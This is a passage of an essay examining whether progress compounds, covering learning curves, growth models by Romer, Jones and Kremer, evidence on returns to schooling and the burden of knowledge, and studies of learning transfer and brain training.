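Many technologies improve at a steady percentage rate, which is compatible with learning that follows a power law. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law looks just like Moore's law when output grows exponentially. If experience grows at rate g, cost falls at rate bg, where b is the exponent in Wright's law.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this on their 51 products by estimating the three rates separately, and the relation held well. For solar panels, cumulative output grew by about 37 percent a year over four decades and prices fell by about 11 percent a year, which matches an exponent of 0.38. The relation holds even for products whose output is erratic, because a running total smooths out the swings. By their approximation, if output grows by 10 percent a year on average and its growth rate typically differs from that average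 by 20 points, the growth rate of cumulative output typically differs from its own average by only 4 or 5 points. As a result, Wright's law predicted past costs only slightly better than a plain exponential trend, even though its predictions used the actual future output.

Solar panel output grew partly because falling prices let the same money buy more panels, and partly because people spent more. For output and prices to change as fast as they did, spending must have grown by about 21 percent a year. If spending had stayed constant, with the same exponent, the price would have followed a power law in time and its annual decline would have shrunk. Hanson used Moore's law as an example of a loop that failed to accelerate, but that loop may be weaker than it looks. Steady progress can come from a slowing process that people keep going with ever more effort, and the research behind chips also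 grew enormously.

This account doesn't fit every case. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites earlier work in which performance grew exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not, though patents are only a rough measure of effort. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, found that exponential trends forecast the costs of 53 technologies reasonably well, but they also mention studies where computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years. These studies are some evidence of acceleration, but they don't show how much of it came from the technology's own feedback.

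### Ideas that build on ideas

Learning by doing is one case of a more general equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology or ability, k is a constant, and r is the feedback exponent. When r is below 1, A grows as a power law in time, with exponent 1/(1 − r). Growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. For a factory with a fixed workforce, r = 2 − 1/b, so an 80 percent learning curve has an r of about −1.1.

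Hanson's engineer fits the same equation. If making herself 1 percent smarter stays equally hard, r is 2. Each 1 percent increase in difficulty per step lowers r by 1, so r is 1 when difficulty rises as fast as ability. The factory on an 80 percent curve corresponds to an engineer whose steps get about 3 percent harder each time, which is far from the threshold.

Growth theorists apply the equation to research. They usually write

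dA/dt = kSA^φ

where S is the number of researchers and A is the level of productivity that existing ideas allow. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help on balance, as calculus helped physicists, and negative if the main effect is that the easy discoveries are gone. With a fixed number of researchers, φ is the feedback exponent.

Paul Romer's 1990 model sets the exponent φ to 1, based on the fact that ideas can be shared in a way objects can't. Only one person can use a particular hammer at a time, but any number can use its design, so each researcher can draw on everything discovered so far. If researchers who know twice as much also add twice as much, a constant number of them produces steady exponential growth. The Uzawa-Lucas model makes the same proportional assumption about people's skills. But being able to share old ideas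 doesn't show that doubling knowledge exactly doubles the rate of discovery, and steady growth depends on φ being exactly 1. With the same number of researchers, the growth rate falls toward zero if φ is 0.9, while knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if φ is 1.1.

With φ = 1, the growth rate equals kS, so the model also makes the testable prediction that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Romer accordingly concludes in *Endogenous Technological Change* that the stock of human capital determines how fast an economy grows.

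*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argues that the records of industrialized countries contradict this. The share of American workers doing research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993 (Jones, 2002), and the workforce also grew, so economic growth should have more than tripled. But American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1880 (*The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones, 2023).

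Jones therefore let φ be less than 1. Each discovery may still help with the next, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain a constant percentage growth rate, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows at rate n, technology grows at n/(1 − φ). Setting φ = 2 − 1/b gives Arrow's result, bn/(1 − b). In the long run n can't exceed population growth, because the share of people who do research can't rise above 100 percent.

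On this view, much of the growth of the past half century was temporary. In a working paper, Jones (2021) argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate because education and the use of talent improved and a larger share of people worked in research. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, and by 2010, 60 percent were. Jones estimates in his slides that the better use of talent accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in output per person over that period, but this gain cannot be repeated once the professions are open to everyone.

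The evidence does not entirely rule out Romer's exponent. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, notes that growth rates did rise over the very long run, and that the stable rate since the war could reflect temporary factors or the difficulty of measuring technology. *Growth Without Scale Effects* offers another explanation, which is that a larger market may lead companies to develop more varieties of similar products, spreading researchers more thinly. Total research can then grow without increasing the effort behind each product, and constant effort could still produce exponential progress on each one.

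These accounts disagree most about what happens if the number of researchers stops growing. In Jones's model growth fades, while in the other two it continues. Since research effort has risen for most of the period with good data, the data don't test that case directly. But they are strong evidence against the simple version of Romer's model and any φ above 1. Kremer points out that such an exponent would have made the growth rate rise by larger and larger amounts even with a constant population. Growth of income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, but there was no comparable rise in the twentieth.

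### Population and technology over the long run

The best case for compounding comes from a much longer period. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, so technology advances faster when the population is larger. In the model, better technology also fed more people for most of history instead of making them richer, because population grew until income was back at its usual low level. Population growth and technological progress therefore reinforced each other.

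The second part makes the loop very strong. Suppose output depends on technology (A), labour and a fixed amount of land, and land's share of income is one third. Doubling A then allows eight times as many people at the same income, so population rises as the cube of A. If φ is 1 and the number of inventors is proportional to population, the loop has a feedback exponent of 3 + 1 = 4.

This is also why diminishing returns to research don't remove the acceleration. If φ is 0, so that old ideas don't help, the loop's exponent is still 3. Growth stops being hyperbolic only if φ is −2 or lower. The research equation predicts fading growth when the number of researchers is fixed, but it can predict explosive growth when better technology increases that number.

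With φ = 1, the model predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population size. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, some of which appear in the table. The last column gives the time the population would take to double at the given growth rate.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
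| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

In his main regression, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. If technological progress were constant, population size and growth would be unrelated.

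Rising growth could still have some other cause that happened to strengthen over time. To check this, Kremer looked at regions that lost contact with one another when the ice age ended around 10,000 BC and the sea covered the land bridges between them. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania came next. Its people lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, everyone had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120.

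That calculation assumes the regions differed only in size, but they also differed in climate, crops and domesticable animals. Kremer's model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When he fitted it to the Old World, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where the estimated density is 0.36. The comparison is still valuable because a worldwide trend of unknown origin can't explain why isolated places advanced at different speeds.

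### How good the data are

Kremer's world population figures before 200 BC are estimates based on archaeology and anthropology, and most of his series comes from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He argued that random errors would hide the relationship between population size and growth instead of creating it, because a population recorded as too small at one date appears to grow too fast afterwards. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates. But in notes on world output hosted by Equitable Growth, the economist Bradford DeLong warns that agreement between such estimates doesn't mean they are correct.

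The long series for world output do not provide an independent check either, because an explosive curve that fits both population and output is partly fitted to the same numbers twice. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for all his estimates before 1500, and DeLong used Kremer's own population series.

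Kremer's own figures show a more serious problem. He reports that population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 percent between then and 1600. The growth rate only doubled, although the average population was about 13 times as large in the second period. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would also have been about 13 times as high. Kremer attributes the centuries of weak growth to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. The figures may instead mean that growth jumped when people took up farming and again with industry, and rose little in between. When he left out the data after 1960, he found statistical signs of a break in 1800. The evidence that growth rates rose enormously is very strong, whatever the errors in the early figures, but the evidence that population followed a smooth hyperbola driven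 by one mechanism is much weaker.

### Why the loop weakened

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population can grow only so fast, since people take years to grow up and have a limited number of children. Technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so income per person rose. Richer people then had fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages mean parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, particularly as women's earnings rise, and that parents invest more in each child's education.

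After that, better technology raised incomes without increasing the population. Kremer used the long-run population record and modern growth rates to estimate both exponents in the research equation. His estimates were 0.4 for φ and 1.2 for population, so research output rises slightly faster than population. While population responded to technology, the loop's exponent was 3 × 1.2 + 0.4, or 4. Without that response, it is only 0.4, well below the threshold of 1. The estimates rest on rough assumptions, including long-run productivity growth of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent, but moderate errors in them wouldn't raise the final exponent above 1.

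In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and extrapolated it, presumably as a joke, to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By the mid-2020s the world had a little over 8 billion people. Kremer's regression predicts growth of more than 4 percent a year at that population, but actual growth was less than 1 percent.

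## What schooling adds to productivity

As incomes rose, parents had fewer children and invested more in each child's education. If schooling keeps multiplying what a person can produce, rising education could in principle replace population growth as the source of accelerating economic growth. Hanson doubted this because schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so later years add less. But the formula economists use most often to measure the value of schooling does not include these diminishing returns.

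### A constant percentage for each year

The economist Jacob Mincer set out the formula in 1974:

ln Y = α + βS + γ₁E + γ₂E²

Y is a worker's earnings, S is years of schooling, and E is years of work experience, which researchers usually estimate as age minus years of schooling minus six. The constant γ₂ is normally negative, because pay rises more slowly late in a career. β is the return to schooling. Since the left side is a logarithm, each year of school raises pay by the same percentage, about 10 percent when β is 0.1.

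If each year of school raises a worker's pay by 10 percent, twelve years multiply it by 1.1¹², or about 3.1. The twelfth year adds nearly 29 percent of an unschooled worker's pay, compared with 10 percent for the first. Pay then grows exponentially with years of school, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim.

This is still not runaway growth, and the formula doesn't show that skill feeds on itself. As Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025) explain in *Causal Returns to Education*, the formula comes from treating school as an investment whose main cost is the pay that students give up. A 20-year-old gives up more pay than a 12-year-old, so a later year of school has to bring a larger reward. If the interest rate were 10 percent and school had no other cost, jobs that require an extra year would have to pay about 10 percent more to attract anyone, regardless of how much students learned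 in that year.

### Returns by level and by country

Across 1,540 estimates collected by Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, each extra year of school is associated with 9.5 percent higher pay on average. The average is 11.3 percent in low-income countries and 9.1 percent in high-income ones.

Within countries, later years of schooling often appear to raise earnings more than earlier ones. IZA World of Labor's *Estimating the return to schooling using the Mincer equation* gives global average returns of about 17 percent a year for university and 10 percent for primary school, with secondary school lowest. This is nearly the reverse of what Hanson's argument suggests, but the groups being compared differ in more than schooling. Universities select their students, and where almost everyone finishes primary school, the few who did not are often older workers who may earn less for other reasons.

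Comparisons across countries and over time fit Hanson's argument better. According to IZA World of Labor, each additional year of average schooling lowers the return by about one percentage point. Since 1980 average schooling worldwide has risen by more than three years, and the return has fallen by 3.5 points. Some of that decline probably happened because more graduates now compete for the jobs that need them, not because of what students learn. New technology raises the demand for educated workers, which can keep returns high even if the last years of school teach less than the first. In the smaller set of studies that Patrinos and Psacharopoulos use to examine cause and effect, the simple wage return was higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

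### Whether school causes the higher pay

People who stay in school longer may be more able or come from richer families, so they might have earned more anyway. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's earning power changes how long they stay in school. A large school-building programme in Indonesia gave children in some regions and birth years better access to school than others. The economist Esther Duflo used these differences to estimate a return of 9.1 percent per year of schooling, while a simple comparison of workers gave 7.8 percent.

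Patrinos and Psacharopoulos found 182 cases in which researchers had estimated the return to schooling using both simple comparisons and natural experiments. The simple comparisons average 7.0 percent and the natural experiments 9.7 percent. The natural-experiment estimates are 12.6 percent in developing countries and 8.3 percent in high-income countries.

The causal estimates are higher, even though removing the advantage of abler students should lower them. One explanation is that new schools and new laws mostly affect poorer children, for whom an extra year may be worth more than average. Another is that surveys record schooling inaccurately, which weakens its apparent link with pay. A third is selective publication, which accounts for about two thirds of the average gap according to earlier research that Patrinos and Psacharopoulos cite.

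Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, argue that selective publication accounts for most of the estimated return. They collected 79 estimates based on laws that made children stay in school longer. The estimates average 8.2 percent, but they put the true figure between 0 and 3 percent. Less precise studies tend to report larger returns, and extending this trend to a perfectly precise study gives about 3 percent. About a quarter of the estimates also lie between 0 and 4 percent. With so many results just above zero, sampling error alone should have pushed many others below it, so Clark and Nielsen conclude that researchers or journals suppressed the negative ones.

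Crawfurd (2026) reanalysed their data in a reply, also called *The Returns to Education*. The 3 percent figure weights noisy and precise estimates equally, and weighting the studies by their precision raises it to 6.5 percent. The true return may differ among the countries and generations that the laws applied to, so the estimates need not form the symmetrical bell curve that the argument about missing negative results assumes. Most of the standard corrections that Crawfurd tried give 5 to 6 percent.

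Crawfurd's argument is stronger, though some versions of the corrections give lower figures, including one of 3.9 percent. Compounded over twelve years of schooling, a 5 percent return multiplies pay by 1.8, while a 10 percent return multiplies it by 3.1. These laws also mostly affect teenagers who would otherwise have left school, so we can't use the results to determine what an eighteenth year of schooling is worth.

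*Zero Returns to Compulsory Schooling in Germany* comes close to testing Hanson's explanation. Pischke and von Wachter found no wage gain when German states added a compulsory year of schooling. They found no evidence that the country's labour market institutions or apprenticeship system explained this. They guess that German pupils learn the basic skills that employers value most at a younger age than pupils elsewhere, in which case the added year would have come after the valuable part of the curriculum.

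### Skill or signal

A degree can raise pay without raising productivity. If more capable and disciplined people find school easier, employers can use a degree to identify them even if the courses taught them nothing useful. Economists call this signaling. Each graduate gains from the degree, but if everyone studied for another year, employers would rank people in the same order and the country would lose a year of everyone's work.

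Patrinos and Psacharopoulos cite two findings that favour the view that schooling raises pay by building skills. One study compared students who barely passed their high-school exit exams with students who barely failed. The two groups had nearly the same ability, but only the first got a diploma, and the study found that the diploma added little to pay. The other finding is that when Colombia's top university reduced the coursework for its degrees, its graduates earned less, although their degrees still came from the same university.

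These tests don't rule out signaling. Employers may notice how many years someone attended even if they ignore the diploma. The German result is also ambiguous, because employers can't learn who is able from a year that everyone has to complete. The evidence suggests that much of the return to schooling comes from skill, but it doesn't establish the exact share.

Education could also make other people more productive, for instance when one worker learns a new technique and colleagues copy it. A compounding loop across society would need such spillovers. *Causal Returns to Education* describes a study of American school-leaving laws that found only limited spillovers. Cui and Martins (2021), in *What Drives Social Returns to Education?*, combined more than 1,000 estimates from 15 countries and found that spillovers weaken as countries develop. They also found signs of selective publication.

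### Two equations for human capital

Whether schooling can sustain growth depends on how existing skill affects further learning. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, built one of his growth models on an equation that follows earlier work by Hirofumi Uzawa:

dh/dt = δ(1 − u)h

Here h is human capital, u is the share of time people spend working, and 1 − u is the share they spend learning. The constant δ is the growth rate of skill under full-time study. If δ is 10 percent a year and people study for a fifth of their time, their skill grows by 2 percent a year indefinitely. This requires someone who knows twice as much to learn twice as much per hour, so the feedback exponent, in the terms used earlier for technology, is exactly 1.

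Yoram Ben-Porath had proposed an equation with diminishing returns in 1967. In a simplified form, it is

dh/dt = B[(1 − u)h]^α − σh

where B measures how well a person learns, σ is the rate at which skill decays, and α is less than 1. Knowledge still helps with further learning, but less than in proportion. Suppose α is 0.5 and a full-time student's skill initially grows by 10 percent a year. Without any decay, skill quadruples in 20 years, by which time its growth rate has halved to 5 percent. If 4 percent of skill decays each year, even a lifetime of full-time study can't raise it above 6.25 times its starting level.

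Bils and Klenow, in *Does Schooling Cause Growth?*, used an equation that they could fit to wage data:

h = H^φ · e^(f(s) + g(x))

H is the human capital of the teachers, and φ measures how much of it carries over to their students. The function f(s) gives the effect of s years of school, and g(x) gives the effect of x years of work experience. For schooling they used

f(s) = θs^(1−ψ)/(1 − ψ)

If ψ is zero, every year of schooling adds the same percentage, as in Mincer's formula. The higher ψ is, the faster the percentage falls with each additional year. Bils and Klenow compared the returns to schooling in 56 countries with different average levels of education, and their best estimates were ψ = 0.58 and θ = 0.32.

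The table applies these values to a worker who would earn $10,000 a year after five years of school. For comparison, it also shows the constant return that gives the same average across the 56 countries.

| Year of school | Raise with diminishing returns | Raise with constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 12.7% ($1,270 a year) | 10.4% ($1,040 a year) |
| 12th | 8.1% ($1,450 a year) | 10.4% ($1,880 a year) |
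| 18th | 6.3% ($1,720 a year) | 10.4% ($3,410 a year) |

With diminishing returns, the eighteenth year of schooling raises pay by half as large a percentage as the sixth, but it adds more money because the student could already earn more. That student also gives up more pay by staying in school. Ignoring interest and tuition, a worker needs about 8 years of higher pay to recover the pay given up during the sixth year, 12 for the twelfth, and 16 for the eighteenth. So Hanson's claim holds for the return on time invested, even though later years can be worth more in dollars.

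The decline may be less steep than this. Bils and Klenow acknowledge that studies within countries typically find constant returns, though these could hide a decline because abler students tend to stay in school longer. The newer averages from Patrinos and Psacharopoulos also differ less between rich and poor countries than these values of ψ and θ imply. But a constant return is nearly four standard errors from Bils and Klenow's estimate.

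### A finite life and a new start

Even with a constant return, extra schooling eventually lowers lifetime output because it leaves fewer years for work. Suppose each year of study raises productivity by 10 percent, however many years came before it, and a person has 60 years to divide between study and work. The table gives the person's total lifetime output, counting a year of unschooled work as 1.

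| Years of study | Output per working year | Years of work | Lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 48 | 151 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 40 | 269 |
| 40 | 45 | 20 | 905 |
| 50 | 117 | 10 | 1,174 |
| 55 | 189 | 5 | 945 |

Lifetime output peaks at about 50 years of study, at nearly eight times the output of someone with a twelve-year education. Beyond that point, only a longer life or better teaching could raise lifetime output. Real students stop much sooner because they would rather have income now than decades later, and because studying longer means giving up work experience, which in Bils and Klenow's data raises pay by about 5 percent in the first year. Diminishing returns also make the peak come earlier.

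The other limit is that a person's skills are lost when they die. Schools have to teach each child to read from the beginning, however well the parents read. A country that keeps everyone in school for twelve years has to pay for those twelve years again in every generation just to maintain the same level of skill.

Some of the older generation's skill does carry over, because better-educated teachers and parents can teach more in the same time. In Bils and Klenow's equation, the exponent φ determines whether this is enough to keep skill growing. Suppose a reform raises each student's skill by 9 percent and φ is 1/3. The first generation gains 9 percent. The second gains another 3 percent because its teachers are better, the third another 1 percent, and so on, until the total levels off at about 13.5 percent. If φ were 1, as Lucas's equation requires, each generation would add as much as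 the last and skill would keep growing with no increase in time at school.

Bils and Klenow used growth records to put an upper limit on φ. The larger φ is, the more of past growth must have come from rising human capital. With their best estimate of diminishing returns, a φ above 0.19 would mean that human capital grew so fast between 1960 and 1990 that technology must have got worse to explain the growth in output. If returns don't diminish at all, the limit rises to 0.67. The world's technology is unlikely to have declined over those three decades, so this is good evidence against a φ of 1.

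A method or a design has neither limit. To raise output by 10 percent through an extra year of school, a country of 100 million workers needs 100 million years of study, and the same again for the workers who replace them. A better design with the same effect has to be found only once, and the effort of finding it doesn't depend on how many people use it. Education can therefore contribute to lasting growth if educated people make discoveries that stay in use after they die. But people who want to make new discoveries first have to learn what earlier ones found.

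### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argued that this requirement grows as knowledge accumulates, because innovators must first learn what earlier ones discovered. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model makes progress depend on a growing number of researchers.) Innovators can spend more years in training, or each learn a smaller part of a field and work in teams.

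The invention of the microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for both responses in the records of 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public website. Among inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The chance that a solo inventor would switch fields for the next patent fell by about 6 percent per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors.

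Jones also compared fields. He measured how much knowledge a patent rests on by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors whose patents rest on more knowledge work in larger teams and switch fields less often. Drug patents, for example, have an average of 2.9 inventors, while patents for amusement devices have 1.4. But inventors in nearly every field start at about age 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required much longer training for the same reward, so those who enter a field that rests on more knowledge learn a narrower part of it instead of studying longer.

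The delay in starting has only a small direct effect. For someone who begins at 29 and works until 65, losing 0.66 years per decade shortens the working life by less than 2 percent per decade. *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026) reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates and other great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. That is a more serious loss, but it leaves most of a career. Specialization may reduce productivity more, because each person can do less alone and has to coordinate with others. In Jones's model, these effects hold down economic growth in much the same way as the exhaustion of easy discoveries.

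The trends are well documented, but their cause is less certain. Teams may have grown partly because communication became cheaper, and the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. Research may use more funding without progressing faster because discoveries have become harder, but *Against the Burden of Knowledge* suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may also waste the money. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the economist Christopher Esposito argues that economic models may overstate how much new inventors have to learn because they count obsolete ideas. A chip designer today, for example, doesn't need to master vacuum tubes. Tools that let people use old results without learning how they work could also reduce how much inventors have to learn.

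### How much growth came from schooling

Despite these limits, schooling can produce a great deal of growth while it is still spreading. Gethin (2023), in *Education and the reduction of global poverty*, estimated what incomes worldwide would have been if schooling had not improved since 1980. Income per person roughly doubled between 1980 and 2019. According to the IMF (2025), this research implies that the increase would have been half as large without the added schooling, with growth of about 1 percent a year instead of 1.8. Among the poorest fifth of the world's people, schooling accounts for 60 to 70 percent of income growth.

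Gethin's method assumes that more schooling raises total labour income by the private return to individual workers. It overstates education's contribution to output if part of that return is signaling, but spillovers to other workers would make it understate that contribution. The share it attributes to education would also be much smaller if Clark and Nielsen were right about returns.

Bils and Klenow also give schooling a large role in average growth but a small one in growth differences between countries. They found that the product of human capital and technology grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year in 85 countries between 1960 and 1990. Under their preferred estimates of diminishing returns, human capital accounts for 1.39 percentage points of this. Yet they concluded that schooling explains less than a third of the tendency of countries with higher enrolment to grow faster. Most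 of those countries had had high enrolment for a long time, so their workers were not gaining years of schooling much faster than workers elsewhere. Part of the link may come from expected growth raising enrolment, because the prospect of higher wages after graduation makes staying in school more attractive.

More schooling raises the level of productivity, so it adds to growth only while the average worker's schooling is rising. If each year of school adds 8 percent to productivity and average schooling rises by one year per decade, schooling adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Once young workers have no more schooling than their predecessors had, the contribution fades over about four decades as older, less educated workers retire.

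The world as a whole is still some way from that point. *The Power of Education Policy* (2025), also from the IMF, reports that the share of people with no schooling fell from 35 to 15 percent between 1980 and 2019, and the share of adults with at least some secondary education rose from 25 to 60 percent. Countries where most young people already finish secondary school and many go to university have less of this growth left.

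Over the same period, the quality of education, as measured by international tests, did not improve, so it could still rise after years of schooling level off. In another paper, Patrinos and Psacharopoulos (2025) report that scoring one standard deviation higher on a test raises earnings by about 15 percent. If better teaching raised everyone's productivity by that much, the gain would be valuable but would again be a level effect.

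### Whether skills raise the growth rate itself

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann argue that better skills raise an economy's growth rate, because a skilled workforce keeps finding and adopting better techniques. They compared countries' growth over several decades with their students' scores on international mathematics and science tests. In their best-known estimates, a country whose students score one standard deviation higher grows about 2 percentage points faster each year. Once they account for test scores, years of schooling explain little more of the difference in growth between countries.

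Other research supports their emphasis on learning. *Measuring Human Capital* (2021), a Naked Capitalism column by the compilers of a database of test results, reports that measured learning is more closely linked to growth than measures based mainly on years of school. But a closer link does not establish that the effect on growth is permanent. After 40 years, a one-time 15 percent increase in output leaves output 15 percent higher, while growth of 4 percent a year instead of 2 makes it about 2.2 times as large.

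Skilled workers could account for a gap of that size only if they benefited the economy far more than their own wages show. Countries with more human capital also use better technology. Bils and Klenow calculated that if human capital caused all of this difference, the spillover to the rest of the economy would be about three quarters as large as the private benefit. Under one of their intermediate sets of assumptions, rising human capital would then have made human capital and technology together grow by 2.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1990. They actually grew by 1.6 percent a year, so technology would again have had to get worse for some other reason.

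Critics also question the timing of the tests. Many of the scores Hanushek and Woessmann used came from tests taken during the period whose growth they were explaining, so growth may have paid for better schools. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship. The fast-growing economies of East Asia also have high scores, and other things they have in common may explain their growth. Hanushek and Woessmann answered part of this with data on immigrants in the United States. Immigrants schooled in their home country earned more if that country had high scores, but home-country scores made no such difference for immigrants schooled in America. This is good evidence that the tests measure useful skills, but a difference in wages is an effect on the level of income rather than on its growth rate.

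Tests based on years of schooling don't support a lasting growth effect either. If education raised growth permanently, countries that had educated their people well in the past should have grown faster. Bils and Klenow found that among countries with the same enrolment in 1960, those with more schooling from earlier years grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Krueger and Lindahl found that the apparent effect of initial schooling on growth depends on statistical assumptions that are inconsistent with the data.

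A temporary growth effect would fit most of this evidence. Bils and Klenow describe a model in which educated workers help a country adopt technology already used elsewhere. The country grows faster while it catches up, which can take decades, and slows as it approaches the most advanced countries. Over 40 years, this could look just like a permanent rise in the growth rate. In countries that already use the best technology, better education can speed up growth only by helping people make new discoveries.

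## Whether people can learn to learn faster

Learning compounds within one person only if what she has already learned makes her learn faster. Suppose a student of Chinese learns ten words an hour. She knows 1,000 words after 100 hours and 2,000 after 200, so her vocabulary grows in a straight line. A study method that doubles her speed makes the line twice as steep but still straight. Her vocabulary would grow exponentially only if her speed rose in proportion to the number of words she knew, and runaway growth would require her speed to rise faster than that.

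A learner could get faster because what she already knows makes new material easier, because she picks up better study methods, or because learning raises her general ability. All three depend on transfer from one task to another.

### Marking words on a page

Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises strengthened general powers such as attention and observation. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this with tasks much like schoolwork. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably better at it. Before and after this training, they were tested on marking words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital As in a jumble of letters. Eight other people took three of these tests twice with no training in between. Their times fell by 5 to 14 percent, though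 they also missed more words, so some of the trained group's extra speed came from taking the tests again.

The training helped much less with the new tasks than with the practised one. In a related experiment, one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time the task took by 30 percent and halved the errors. When they marked other parts of speech, the time fell by less than 5 percent and the errors rose from 15 to 50. Among the five people trained on e and s, accuracy improved most on pairs that included one of those letters. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed such gains to elements the two tasks shared.

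They warned that the individual figures were rough, partly because some pages were harder than others. Their tests also measured how well people did a new task on the first attempt. Someone with training might do no better than an untrained person at first and still learn the task faster.

### Monkeys that learned how to learn

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow found that monkeys got faster at learning with practice. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes the experiment. A monkey saw two objects and got food if it moved the right one. Its first choice was a guess, but the result showed which object was right, so Harlow could measure learning by the second choice. He gave the monkeys 344 of these problems, each with new objects. Their second choice was right 52 percent of the time in the first eight problems and more than 90 percent of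 the time in the last 112.

The monkeys could not have done this by remembering particular objects. They behaved as if they had learned a rule to stay with an object that had food and otherwise switch to the other one. Harlow called the result a learning set.

How widely a learning set transferred depended on what the monkeys had practised. In one later experiment, monkeys that had practised only six pairs of objects over 2,000 trials learned new problems no better than untrained monkeys. In another, three monkeys that had practised telling colours apart started at chance on shapes, but mastered the shape problems faster than they had mastered the colour problems. Thorndike and Woodworth's method would have missed a benefit like that. But the experiment had only three monkeys, and the shapes may have been easier to tell apart.

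Harlow's monkeys learned to learn, but this kind of gain has a limit. Nobody can solve one of these problems in less than one informative trial, and by the end the monkeys nearly always needed only one. According to *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012), Harlow defined a learning set as learning to learn efficiently "in the situations the animal frequently encounters". A rule for finding food under objects doesn't help a monkey find a better rule.

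### Brain training

Brain-training programs are meant to improve a general ability that many tasks depend on. The usual target is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If training improved it, people might reason better and learn most subjects faster. Psychologists call improvement on tasks similar to the trained one near transfer, and improvement on quite different tasks, such as mathematics, far transfer.

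*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) combined data from 14 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The data covered 21,968 participants and included working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. Near transfer remained after the researchers allowed for placebo effects, which arise when people do better because they expect to. Far transfer was negligible, and it disappeared after they corrected for placebo effects and selective publication. The true effects also varied little between studies, so the average is unlikely to hide a few programs that work well.

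*Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found the same pattern as Thorndike and Woodworth. Across 2,375 children, training improved performance on other memory tasks in proportion to how closely they resembled the trained one. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) reviewed 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial working-memory program, and found far transfer close to zero.

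People with better working memory usually do better at school, so these results can seem surprising. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* confirms the link between working memory and algebra. The students trained on the n-back task, in which people compare each item with one they saw several steps earlier, but their algebra did not improve. The paper suggests that the training teaches people to use their working memory more efficiently on that task without giving them more of it.

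Some researchers still find far transfer. Of 16 meta-analyses reviewed in *Training Willpower*, four found a significant effect, although the review counts some fairly similar mental tasks as far transfer. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons and found a significant benefit. It showed that Sala and Gobet had left out near-transfer results for some comparisons but not others. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* reports a weak gain in reasoning after attention training. Small benefits may therefore exist, particularly for young children. But a weak gain in reasoning could compound only if it made the next round of training much more effective, and these studies provide no evidence that it does.

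### Whether knowledge speeds up learning

Prior knowledge is a more promising way to speed up learning. A student who knows algebra can follow a calculus lesson that would otherwise make no sense to her. Education researchers use the term "Matthew effect" for the idea that students who start ahead also learn faster, so the gap keeps widening.

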